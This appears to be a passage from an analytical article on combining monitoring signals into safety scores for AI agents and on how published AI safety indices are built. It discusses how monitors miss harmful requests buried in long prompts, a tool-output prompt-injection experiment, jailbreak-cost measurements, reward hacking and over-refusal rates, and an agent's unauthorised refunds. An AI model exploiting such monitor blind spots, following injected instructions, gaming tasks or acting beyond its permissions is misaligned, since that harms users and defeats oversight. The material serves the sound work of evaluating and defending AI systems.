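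Adding up sub-scores also assumes that the signals don't interact. The OECD handbook calls this condition preference independence, which means that the rate at which one signal trades against another must not depend on the values of the rest. It cites laboratory experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together did much more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects. An agent's signals could interact in a similar way. A misleading reply may be a nuisance when the agent can only talk, and much worse when the agent also issues refunds nobody authorised.

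For composites in which a good score on one goal must not make up for a bad score on another, the handbook recommends methods that compare the alternatives signal by signal and use only their order. These methods don't protect against a dangerous sub-score, because they ignore the size of each change, including the drop from 80 to 20. Week 2 is better on three of the agent's four signals, so it ranks higher unless unauthorised actions have more than half of the total weight.

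Another problem with adding up ranks is that a buyer comparing several AI agents could get a different winner because the worst candidate dropped out. In an example from the handbook, four countries are ranked on seven indicators, with 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third. Country a leads with 13 points, followed by b with 12, c with 11 and d with 6. Once the analyst removes d and scores the others again, c leads with 8 points, followed by b with 7 and a with 6.

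### Masking in a transformer index

*Masking* occurs when a composite stays good although one component is in a dangerous state, as happens with the arithmetic mean in week 2. With equal weights and perfect scores on its other signals, the agent would keep a composite of at least 75 however many unauthorised actions it took. Rath's drift index has the same weakness, because its behavioural boundaries component could score 0 without setting off the alarm.

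Das and Cheim (2020), in *Transformer assessment using health index*, worked through a popular index for power transformers. Engineers rate each of 24 criteria from 4 (good) down to 0 and multiply the rating by a weight. Three of the criteria concern the tap changer, a switch that adjusts the voltage, and the other 21 concern the rest of the transformer. The index is

health index = 60 × (transformer points / maximum) + 40 × (tap changer points / maximum)

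The weights of the 21 transformer criteria add up to 96, and the infrared scan has a weight of 10. If the scan shows that the cooling radiators are completely blocked and everything else is perfect, the index is 60 × 86/96 + 40 = 93.75. With a partly blocked radiator, a high load and gases in the oil that indicate overheating, Das and Cheim get 89.06. That figure matches a load rating of 2. With the worst rating, 0, the index would be 85.9. All three results fall in the top band, from 85 to 100, which means "very good" condition and an expected life of at least 15 years.

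In the second part of the article, Das and Cheim (2021) tested a revised scheme with 15 criteria, which merges nine minor ones into a single visual inspection. They assumed a transformer whose only problem was its foundation or anchorage, and gave the visual inspection a 0. The index was 93.3. The arithmetic is correct. The twelve transformer criteria have a total weight of 90, of which the visual inspection accounts for 10, so the index is 60 × 80/90 + 40 = 93.3. Yet a bad foundation can tilt the transformer until its bushings (the insulated terminals) fail, or break a pipe and spill the oil.

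Under the schemes' own rules, the masking is worse than this. In the original version, the foundation has a weight of 1, so a foundation rating of 0 would leave the index at 99.4. The revised version gives a 0 only when an inspection finds problems with more than four items, so a foundation problem alone would earn a 3 and leave the index at 98.3. A transformer with a perfect score for its tap changer and 0 for everything else gets 40, which is "poor" but not "very poor".

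Das and Cheim calculated these cases for an imaginary transformer, so the cases don't show how often real indices miss a fault. Both worked for the ABB group and favour a replacement based on failure probabilities, which Cheim had helped to develop, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Changing the weights can't fix the problem. A criterion that drops to 0 pushes the index out of the top band only if it has more than 15% of the total weight, and at most six of the revised scheme's fifteen criteria can have that much.

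Harsher scoring doesn't necessarily prevent masking either. Das and Cheim describe a tiered scheme that gives the worst rating −20 points instead of 0 before weighting. A transformer with the worst possible results for heat and physical condition still scores 60. Engineers carry out the second round of tests only on transformers that score below 55, so masking also keeps this one from being tested further.

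Das and Cheim suggest judging each way of failing separately, or letting the worst one determine the result. They also summarise a 2019 CIGRE guide that uses a veto. The guide uses levels A to E to score transformers and adds a level F for those that the owner should disconnect as soon as possible. Good results elsewhere cannot offset an F because it has no score.

### Putting the worst component first

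Some engineers combine the worst component's condition and the average in one score. Transformer Technology's *A Practical Approach for Assessing Transformer Asset Health Indices* describes a two-part number. The digit before the decimal point is the condition of the worst component, from 1 (good) to 5 (at high risk of failing soon). The digits after it are a weighted sum of all the measurements, from .00 (best) to .99 (worst). In the article's example, the bushings are the worst component with a 4, and the weighted sum is 0.284, so the transformer scores 4.28.

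Sorting by this number ranks transformers by their worst component and uses the weighted sum only to order those in the same group. In a sample fleet, a transformer with 5.12 ranks first even though its weighted sum, 0.12, is close to good. If green, amber and red counted as 1, 2 and 3 and the decimals showed how far the mean was below 100, the customer-service agent would go from 2.33 to 3.30. Week 2 would then be more urgent, which fits CIGRE's condition that a poorer score must mean a more urgent state.

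The two-part number looks like an ordinary measurement, so it is easy to misuse. The average of 1.10 and 5.10 is 3.10, even if no component is in condition 3. The step from 4.99 to 5.00 can also mean much more than the step from 4.10 to 4.90. The article derives failure probabilities from the scale as if it were continuous, though it describes the probabilities as only illustrative. Its authors work for Camlin Energy and keep the thresholds between the conditions secret, so outsiders can copy the format but can't check the grading.

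Air quality indices go further and report only the worst pollutant. EPA's *Technical Assistance Document for the Reporting of Daily Air Quality* (2018), from the US Environmental Protection Agency, first converts each pollutant's concentration C to a common scale from 0 to 500:

index = (I_high − I_low) / (C_high − C_low) × (C − C_low) + I_low

C_low and C_high are the limits of the band that contains the concentration, and I_low and I_high are the index values at those limits. An ozone concentration of 0.078 parts per million lies in the band from 0.071 to 0.085, where index values run from 101 to 150, and the formula gives 126. In the same example, fine particles score 102 and carbon monoxide 90. The air quality index is the highest of the three values, 126. Local agencies must name the pollutant responsible, here ozone, and list the groups at risk from every pollutant above 100. AirNow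 (2026), the agency's air quality service, has since published an updated edition of the document.

Taking the worst value is only fair if equal numbers mean roughly equal harm. The European Environment Agency's *The European Air Quality Index* explains that the index's designers tried to achieve this by setting the upper bands for fine particles first, then choosing bands for the other pollutants with about the same health risk. They adjusted some of those bands to match legal alert levels. An operator who uses the lowest sub-score as an AI agent's overall score needs the same kind of calibration. Otherwise the signal with the strictest limit will determine the score nearly every week.

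When the overall score is the worst sub-score, missing data can make it look better than it is. The US guidance notes that a hazy day can have a green forecast because some areas forecast ozone but not particles. The European index handles this well. It shows a monitoring station in grey if the station has data on too few pollutants, unless those data already indicate poor air or worse, in which case it uses the matching colour. More data could only make the result worse, so incomplete data can show that the air is bad but not that it is good. If the customer-service agent's tool logs went missing for a week, the operator could likewise report a red result from the other signals, but not a green one.

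### When averaging works better

A composite can also set off an alarm when every sub-score is acceptable, which is the opposite of masking. If all four of the agent's sub-scores were 45, none would be red, but their mean would fall below an alarm threshold of 50. Such an alarm can be the earliest sign of real trouble, but it can also be false, for example when one cause, such as too many refusals, lowers two sub-scores at once.

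Adding sub-scores can reveal a risk that no single one shows, and hospitals rely on this. The National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to notice patients who are getting worse, gives each vital sign up to 3 points and adds them up. A patient with 22 breaths a minute, a pulse of 115 and a temperature of 38.5 °C gets 2, 2 and 1 points. No single value is extreme, but the total of 5 calls for an urgent response. A rule based only on the worst sign would give this patient a 2. Because a low total can hide one dangerous sign, a 3 on any sign also prompts a review, whatever the total. Hospitals can check whether each trigger is worth the extra work, because they learn which patients later died or needed intensive care.

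Averaging also reduces chance errors, while taking the minimum tends to select the sub-score with the largest downward error. Suppose each sub-score has a true value of 80 and a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The mean of four sub-scores is still 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The minimum of four is about 70 on average, and the minimum of twelve is about 64. Adding signals therefore lowers the minimum on average, even when the true values stay the same. Rare events are a particular problem. If the agent takes one unauthorised action a week on average, it will take three or more in about one week in twelve by chance, which lowers the minimum to 40 or less.

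In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for silent failures, in which an AI agent leaves a task unfinished without any error message. They studied 165 runs of an agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. They added three signals with equal weights: how far the model's activations were from those in successful runs, how far the text was from the text of those runs, and whether a tool had returned an error.

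When the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the sum caught 58% of the failures, activations alone caught 47%, and text alone caught 49%. But at 20% false alarms, text alone caught 79% and the sum caught 71%. Only 21 of the runs were successful, so these differences are uncertain. Fitting the weights to labelled failures improved the detector very little, which is encouraging for operators without such labels.

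A weekly score can reasonably take the mean of several noisy signals of similar severity, such as complaints about different topics. Unauthorised actions should stay outside that mean and have their own limit.

### From steps to sessions

Many signals already combine several scores before they enter the formula. An agent's session can have hundreds of steps, and a monitor may score each one from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous). The operator has to turn these scores into one verdict on the session. For example, one session of 1,000 steps might have a single step that scores 0.99, while another of the same length has ten steps in a row that score 0.60. All other steps in both sessions, including the last, score 0.01.

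| Rule | One step at 0.99 | Ten steps at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all steps | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Last step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean of the three highest steps | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Highest mean of ten steps in a row | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The mean hardly reacts to either the single spike or the sustained rise, and it reacts even less in longer sessions, so a user could hide a harmful request by surrounding it with harmless text. The maximum catches both events but ranks the spike higher. The two rules between the mean and the maximum rank the sustained rise higher, which is better if single spikes are mostly noise and worse if a single step can delete a database.

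Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems at Google DeepMind, as they report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on long prompts. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the harmful ones combined an attack request with large amounts of ordinary code. A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of the attacks. One that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but flagged 82.1% of the harmless long prompts.

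The selected probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had introduced the basic rule, the maximum of rolling means. The probes also differ in ways other than how they combine scores, so the rule doesn't explain the whole improvement. Training also matters. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9% of the long attacks when trained only on short prompts. Adding long prompts to the training reduced that to 1.3% but took 22 times the resources.

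Kramár and colleagues compare probes using a weighted average of their error rates on different kinds of prompts. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. The averaging probe's overall error of 6.2% masks the fact that it misses nearly every attack in a long prompt.

No aggregation rule is best for every kind of failure. Naagarajan and Streif compared the maximum, the mean, the mean of the three highest steps and the last step on 13 datasets. They measured AUROC, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The maximum was best or tied for best on only three. On arithmetic problems, a mistake tends to affect several steps slightly, so averaging over steps often worked better. With one model, the mean of the three highest steps reached 0.853 and the maximum 0.809.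 When an agent gave up on a customer's request, a single step usually stood out. On one such dataset, the maximum reached 0.810 and the mean only 0.651.

The order of the calculations also matters when a session has several signals. Suppose one signal scores 0.9 and then 0.1 over two steps, while another scores 0.1 and then 0.9. Taking each signal's maximum and then averaging gives 0.9. Averaging the signals at each step and then taking the maximum gives 0.5. Naagarajan and Streif combine the steps first, whereas *DreamGuard* (2026), a system that can stop an agent in the middle of a task, combines the signals first. Combining the signals first suits dangers that arise when two things happen together, such as reading a customer's private data and sending an email in the same step.

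### False alarms add up over a session

The maximum gives every step a chance to raise a false alarm. If the false-positive rate is p per step and the steps are independent, a harmless session of n steps sets off an alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a false-positive rate of p = 0.1% and steps are independent, a run of n = 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false positive. To keep that chance at 1%, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 steps. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the same calculation for retries, where a false-positive rate of 5% becomes 40.1% over ten chances. Real steps resemble their neighbours, so the true figure may be lower or somewhat higher. Without assuming independence, we know only that it lies between p and n × p.

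Under this formula, a weekly score can change because sessions get longer, even if the agent behaves as before. With p = 0.1%, about 10% of harmless 100-step sessions set off an alarm. If customers start giving the agent longer tasks and sessions grow to 1,000 steps, the share of flagged sessions will rise sixfold. The operator can avoid this by calibrating separate thresholds for short and long sessions.

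### Setting the alarm threshold

The usual remedy is to set the threshold on whole sessions instead of single steps:

1. Collect harmless sessions that resemble those in live use.
2. Record the highest step score in each one.
3. Set the threshold so that only the permitted share of these maxima exceeds it.
4. In use, raise an alarm at the first step that crosses the threshold.

This handles the dependence between steps, because each session contributes only one number. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate their monitor on whole outputs in this way, with the sign reversed because their scores measure safety. On mathematics problems, the monitor flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps on average, so a user would have seen only part of the wrong answer. An operator who is more worried about misses can use their method to limit missed detections instead of false alarms, but false alarms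 then increase. The method also uses the same threshold for every step, even if scores tend to rise or fall during a conversation.

How many harmless sessions this takes depends on the guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues' simpler version keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit on average over possible calibration sets. It requires

n / (n + 1) × observed false-alarm rate + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ permitted rate

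Even with no false alarms among the n calibration sessions, a permitted rate of 5% needs n to be at least 19.

Gao asks for 95% confidence that the particular threshold chosen stays within the limit. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless sessions, the chance that more than 5% of future harmless sessions exceed it is at most 0.95ᵐ, which drops below 5% at m = 59. A limit of 10% needs 29 sessions, and a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995. The sessions have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten sessions.

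Gao then tested how reliable such thresholds are. In one experiment, an attacker hid instructions in the output of an agent's tool, and a monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. The agent attempted each task ten times. One version of the monitor, based on average activations, had a high AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. But at the threshold for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. AUROC summarises how well the monitor ranks cases across all thresholds, while an operator with a tight limit on false alarms can use only a small range of them.

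The thresholds for 10% false alarms failed in the other direction, by allowing too many. The two main monitors that used activations raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of the tasks with at least one harmless attempt. Gao calculates that chance alone would rarely produce such an excess, so the calibration tasks probably differed from the test tasks. The experiment covers one small model and has slightly fewer positive tasks than the 40 Gao had required in advance. In two other experiments, monitors that combined activations with text and other visible information detected 64% and 72% of true cases at the threshold for 5% false alarms, with actual false-alarm rates below 3%. In a fourth experiment, Gao had only 23 independent harmless units and did not set a threshold.

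A calibrated threshold can also stop a monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) presents a monitor meant to warn of an agent's failure while the task is still under way. With a 10% limit on false alarms, 25 of its 48 test runs raised no alerts, including all 12 on a set of web tasks. The monitor sorts situations into a few risk levels, and successful sessions reached the highest level so often that alerting even at that level would have exceeded the limit. The monitor did best on a customer-service benchmark, where it caught 84% of failures with 9% false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alert would earn a sub-score of 100, like the coffee brand's gate, and the same test with planted violations would reveal the problem.

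Ties between scores can also break the limit. An earlier *PrefixGuard* calculation used less precise numbers, which let scores exactly at the threshold count as above it. This raised both the false-alarm rate and the share of failures caught.

Operators can use more than one threshold. *DreamGuard* has one for putting an action on hold and another, with a stricter limit on false alarms, for blocking it. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of the prompts to the language model gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or the model alone, although the error margins are wide.

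When failures are rare, most flags are false even after calibration. If 1% of runs fail, only 6% of the flags from Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector are correct at the 10% setting, so they recommend choosing the threshold based on how many alerts people can handle.

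## How published AI safety indices are put together

Buyers and regulators rarely see an operator's logs, so they judge AI systems by indices that outsiders publish. Four of these are Artificial Analysis' Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a leaderboard from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, and the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how FAR.AI's figures are produced.

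All four indices are based on periodic tests or expert grading, not live traffic. The closest to live traffic is one of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators, which covers publicly reported incidents.

| Index | What it rates | Inputs | Scale | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Models | Five evaluations with harmful and harmless requests | Higher is safer | Weighted mean of two rates |
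| Future of Life Institute | Companies | Expert grades in six domains | 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+) | Plain average of graders, then of domains |
| FAR.AI (Timm and colleagues) | Models | 1,000 random jailbreaks, 360 harmful requests | Dollars, higher is safer | Average cost of finding one reliable jailbreak |
| Gray Swan | Models | 17 benchmarks | Mostly failure rates, lower is safer | Separate results, no total on the front page |

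An operator can't work out from a test score alone how many harmful replies to expect, because that also depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose a model carries out 2% of the harmful requests in a test and does the same in real use. At a company where one in 10,000 requests is harmful, it will give 2 harmful replies per million requests. At a company where one in 100 is harmful, the same model, with the same published score, will give 200.

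### Artificial Analysis: refusing and answering

Artificial Analysis's index, launched on 1 December 2026, combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. One of the five, FORTRESS-AA, builds on an existing benchmark. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) introduced that benchmark, which has 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, each with its own scoring rubric. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the original benchmark, explains that every adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart because other benchmarks often test jailbreaks and over-refusal separately.

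The composite follows the same idea, with a refusal rate for harmful requests and an answer rate for harmless ones:

score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × answer rate

Artificial Analysis calls this a "refusal-weighted mean" and cites the nature of the harms to justify the extra weight. Any w above 50% fits that description, and the choice of w can decide which model scores higher. In an invented example, a strict model refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, while a lenient model refuses 88% and answers 95%. The last column shows a model that refuses everything.

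| Weight on refusals | Strict model | Lenient model | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.0 | 91.5 | 50 |
| 60% | 86.8 | 90.8 | 60 |
| 70% | 89.6 | 90.1 | 70 |
| 75% | 91.0 | 89.8 | 75 |
| 90% | 95.2 | 88.7 | 90 |

The strict model takes the lead at a weight of about 71%, or about 74% with a weighted geometric mean, so the type of mean matters much less here than the weight. At a weight of 90%, even the model that refuses everything beats the lenient one, which defeats the purpose of including harmless requests.

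Either ranking can be right, depending on how the model will be used. The lenient model carries out six times as many harmful requests as the strict one, which would rule it out for a public chatbot used by teenagers. A chemical company whose staff often ask legitimate questions about toxic substances might prefer it, since the strict model would refuse almost a third of the harmless requests. The two rates would help both buyers more than the average would. Artificial Analysis makes them easier to compare by also charting the refusal rate separately.

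The index covers only part of the five-area risk taxonomy that the company published with it. The areas are cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. Version one tests offensive cyber requests and some kinds of harmful content, including self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It leaves deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), malicious tool calls, data protection and bias to later versions.

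Artificial Analysis says it started with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, as a baseline. It left out bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context. This is a sensible start because a refusal rate means little when people disagree about what a model should refuse. The launch article also mentions recent incidents in which models pursued their goals persistently and caused harm along the way, but the index doesn't measure that kind of behaviour yet. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the customer-service agent from the earlier sections would issue refunds without permission.

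Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, with whatever filters those include. It runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. The aim is to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a classifier.

The index can understate how safe an open-weight model will be once a company deploys it with a filter. Suppose the model alone refuses 80% of harmful requests and the filter stops 70% of the rest. The deployed system then blocks 94%, but the index would use 80%. Part of any gap between open and proprietary models on this index comes from the test conditions, and that part isn't evidence that the open models had worse training.

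The score can show that, at the weight Artificial Analysis chose, model A balanced refusing and answering better than model B on requests about a few widely condemned harms, but it can't show that model A is safer.

### FAR.AI: the price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI asks how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, but that a comparison across companies is needed because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

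Timm and colleagues built jailbreaks by combining 67 known building blocks, and ran 1,000 random combinations against each model. To save money, they tested the jailbreaks in three stages, separately for each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber):

1. Try each jailbreak on 8 harmful requests and keep it if it works on at least half.
2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests, again with a pass mark of one half.
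3. Try the remaining ones on all 72 requests in the domain. A jailbreak that works on at least 75% of them counts as *universal*.

A jailbreak needs to pass in only one domain to count in a model's total. The results from July 2026 fall into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | Average cost of finding one | In 500 tries designed by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists | 0 |
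| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, so it depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. If 1,000 random jailbreaks all fail, the true share that work could still be as high as 0.4%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Another 1,000 failures would halve that upper limit and roughly double the dollar bound for the same model. The leaderboard therefore can't show which of the two top models is harder to break.

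The 75% cutoff also hides differences between models. A model on which dozens of jailbreaks worked 70% of the time would look the same as one on which no jailbreak ever worked. Timm and colleagues chose a high cutoff so that a few ambiguous requests could not change the result, and they also report average success rates.

Judging errors make the cutoff even stricter. Three automated evaluators based on GPT-5.4-mini score each reply, and all three have to agree before it counts as a success. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, this combination had a false-positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of the true successes. If those error rates applied to every jailbreak, one that really worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on 0.9 × 76.4% + 0.1 × 2.3%, or 69%, and would miss the cutoff. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the cutoff on average.

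In biology the evaluators missed 33% of successes, so on average even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. The miss rate must be lower for some jailbreaks, because an expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. The human-labelled sample also contained many replies that the evaluators had rejected, which can exaggerate the share they miss. Still, the counts are probably too low. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it doesn't affect the comparison, because the error rates were similar across models. Their argument is convincing for Gemini and Grok, where the evaluators missed 24.7% and 23.0%, but the Claude and GPT models had few successes from which to estimate a miss rate.

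The headline price can also obscure a weaker domain. On Grok 4.5, a universal jailbreak in the cyber domain cost only $24 to find, less than half the overall figure, and the $24 is what matters to an attacker who wants help with hacking. The totals also don't show how each domain changed between models. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks left in biology, but it had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four domains.

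The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is the cost of a jailbreak that works reliably in at least one domain. The announcement overstates this result when it says that $58 was enough for an attack that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested". Jailbreaks found by random search tended to work in only one domain, and even the expert found none that was universal in biology.

The test leaves out agents, open-weight models and attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models, but FAR.AI considered them too expensive to run at this scale. The test also doesn't check whether the harmful answers are accurate. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would do as well as Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI presents the leaderboard as a minimum standard, so failing shows that a model lacks defences its competitors already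 use, but passing doesn't certify it as secure. According to the figure for Grok, an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, choosing jailbreaks at random, would spend about $58 to find one that works reliably in some domain.

### The Future of Life Institute: grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute grades companies, so most of its evidence concerns policies and practices. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected public documents, test results, news reports and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

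The domains have equal weights, but the 37 indicators inside them have no fixed weights. The institute wanted the experts to emphasise whatever they considered most critical, and admits that this makes consistency harder. It also keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

Small changes in the score are therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition to 2.28 in the summer edition. Because a C+ starts at 2.3, its grade fell to a C. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators (major incidents and military use) and one expert joined the panel. Either change could easily account for the 0.03-point difference.

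Only one domain, Current Harms, is mainly about outcomes, and it contributes a sixth of the total. That sixth decides little, as a comparison of three companies shows:

| | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D+ | F | F |
| Current Harms | D− | C− | C− |
| Safety Frameworks | C− | D− | D− |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | D+ | F | D− |
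| Information Sharing | D+ | D | D |
| **Overall score** | **1.32** | **0.88** | **0.87** |

Meta ranks fourth of nine, ahead of both Chinese companies, although both score higher than Meta on Current Harms. Each letter grade covers a range of scores (a D− runs from 0.7 to just under 1.0), so the grades give only an estimate of where the order would change. Z.ai would overtake Meta at some Current Harms weight between 38% and 49% of the total, if the other five domains shared the rest equally.

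Several of the inputs to Current Harms are collections of tests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues assembled the five benchmarks in one of them, *HELM Safety*, because developers were reporting results on different and often narrow sets of tests. Another is the Risk Index from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the index as a plain average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100. Lower scores are safer, which is the reverse of the institute's grades.

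If the experts gave all nine indicators in the domain equal weight and judged the CAIS input by its Risk Index, each of the six tests would make up 1/6 × 1/9 × 1/6, or about 0.3%, of a company's overall score. A company could therefore completely fail the test of a model's refusals of virology questions with little effect on its grade.

The institute also says it can't verify what companies report about themselves and has no good public evidence on some important practices, such as how companies protect model weights from theft. It expects benchmarks and documented incidents to understate real harm because they miss effects such as psychosis linked to chatbots.

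Anthropic's C+ in the AI Safety Index means that seven experts judged its documented safety practices to be better than those of eight competitors, but still mediocre. Readers easily mistake such a grade for a statement about a company's products or its conduct in general. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, calls Anthropic the safest AI company in the world because of its C+, and finds a contradiction in the reported link between its technology and an attack on a school in Iran. The grade doesn't contradict that report, because military use is only one of the index's 37 indicators. The experts criticised Anthropic's military engagements, and the company still led five of the six domains. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) is more careful and notes that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in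 production.

### Gray Swan: one result per hazard

Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, runs new models on them and publishes a report for each model. The front page of its tracker gives no overall score. Here are some of the results from November 2026, with lower values safer:

| Model | Help with chemical weapons | Help with biological weapons | Reward hacking | Sycophancy | Dark patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
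| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | | |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | | |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | | |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | | | 18.6% | 17.0% | 30.7% |

Blanks mark results that the front page doesn't show. The two columns on weapons give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The reward hacking figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Dark patterns are manipulative ways of steering users.

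The first three models rank in the same order on each of the three hazards they share here. Any average with positive weights would keep that order, so a buyer would learn nothing new from a total. A total would be misleading for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The plain mean of its three figures is 22.1%, against 6.6% for Gemini 4 Neon, but the two means cover mostly different hazards, and only the reward hacking figures are comparable.

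A total for the whole tracker would have the same problem. The tracker covers 78 models, of which 54 have results for chemical misuse and 20 for reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has 8. Averaging each model's available results would repeat the error in the American hospital ratings, where each measure's weight depended on how many others a hospital reported.

Separate results also need careful reading, because the misuse figures are for one attempt and attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would become 51% after 50 attempts, and a 5.7% chance would become 95%, so the fourfold difference would shrink to less than twofold. Repeated attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent, but the single-attempt figure almost certainly understates what a persistent attacker can achieve.

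Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the items are any good. The tracker's results support claims about one hazard at a time, such as "In tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than Gemini 4 Neon." Buyers have to decide for themselves how much each hazard matters.

### Do the indices agree?

The Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI both published results in July 2026, and four companies appear in both:

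| Company | Overall score (Future of Life Institute) | Current Harms | Cost of a universal jailbreak (Timm and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | Over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Over $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | $278 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | $58 |

The rankings are compatible, but with only four companies and a tie at the top, two unrelated rankings would agree this well by chance one time in twelve.

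The gaps between companies differ greatly between the two rankings. The institute puts Google DeepMind close behind OpenAI and far ahead of xAI. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, Google's model is close to xAI's, and finding a jailbreak for OpenAI's costs at least 50 times as much. The institute gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade even on Current Harms.

Most of this follows from how the two indices work. Current Harms includes privacy, military use and watermarking, none of which makes a model harder to jailbreak. The institute names watermarking as one of Google DeepMind's strengths. The other five domains cover matters such as whistleblower policies and published safety frameworks. A buyer worried about misuse should give more weight to FAR.AI's result, while an investor or regulator who wants to know how a company is run will learn more from the institute's grades.

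In Gray Swan's November results, OpenAI's newest models also ranked ahead of Google's on all three hazards in the table. This weakly supports the July ranking, because the models are newer and the tests are different.

Rankings can also differ because only some indices count over-refusal. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a very strict model could lead FAR.AI's leaderboard and still rank lower on the Artificial Analysis index. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found truthfulness and strictness in refusing to be separate factors, so a model that ranks high on refusals may still do poorly on a hazard like sycophancy.

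Indices also differ in how they treat open-weight models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they fared worst as autonomous agents on a new tracker, apparently Gray Swan's. Artificial Analysis tests them without filters, and FAR.AI doesn't test them. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the lowest-scoring companies include both open and closed developers. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its researcher Sabina Nong warned Krishan against concluding too much from this pattern, because xAI, an American company with closed models, scores about the same as DeepSeek, a Chinese company with open models. Counting how many indices rank open models last can't show a buyer whether they are less safe, because the indices compare different things.

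All of these results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2. A provider can also change the model behind a service without changing the service's name, and the old score would still appear beside that name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that item response theory can detect such changes, and that for several benchmarks about ten well-chosen prompts are enough to estimate a model's score. A customer could run a check of that size every week.

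## Where the comparison with machine sensors fails

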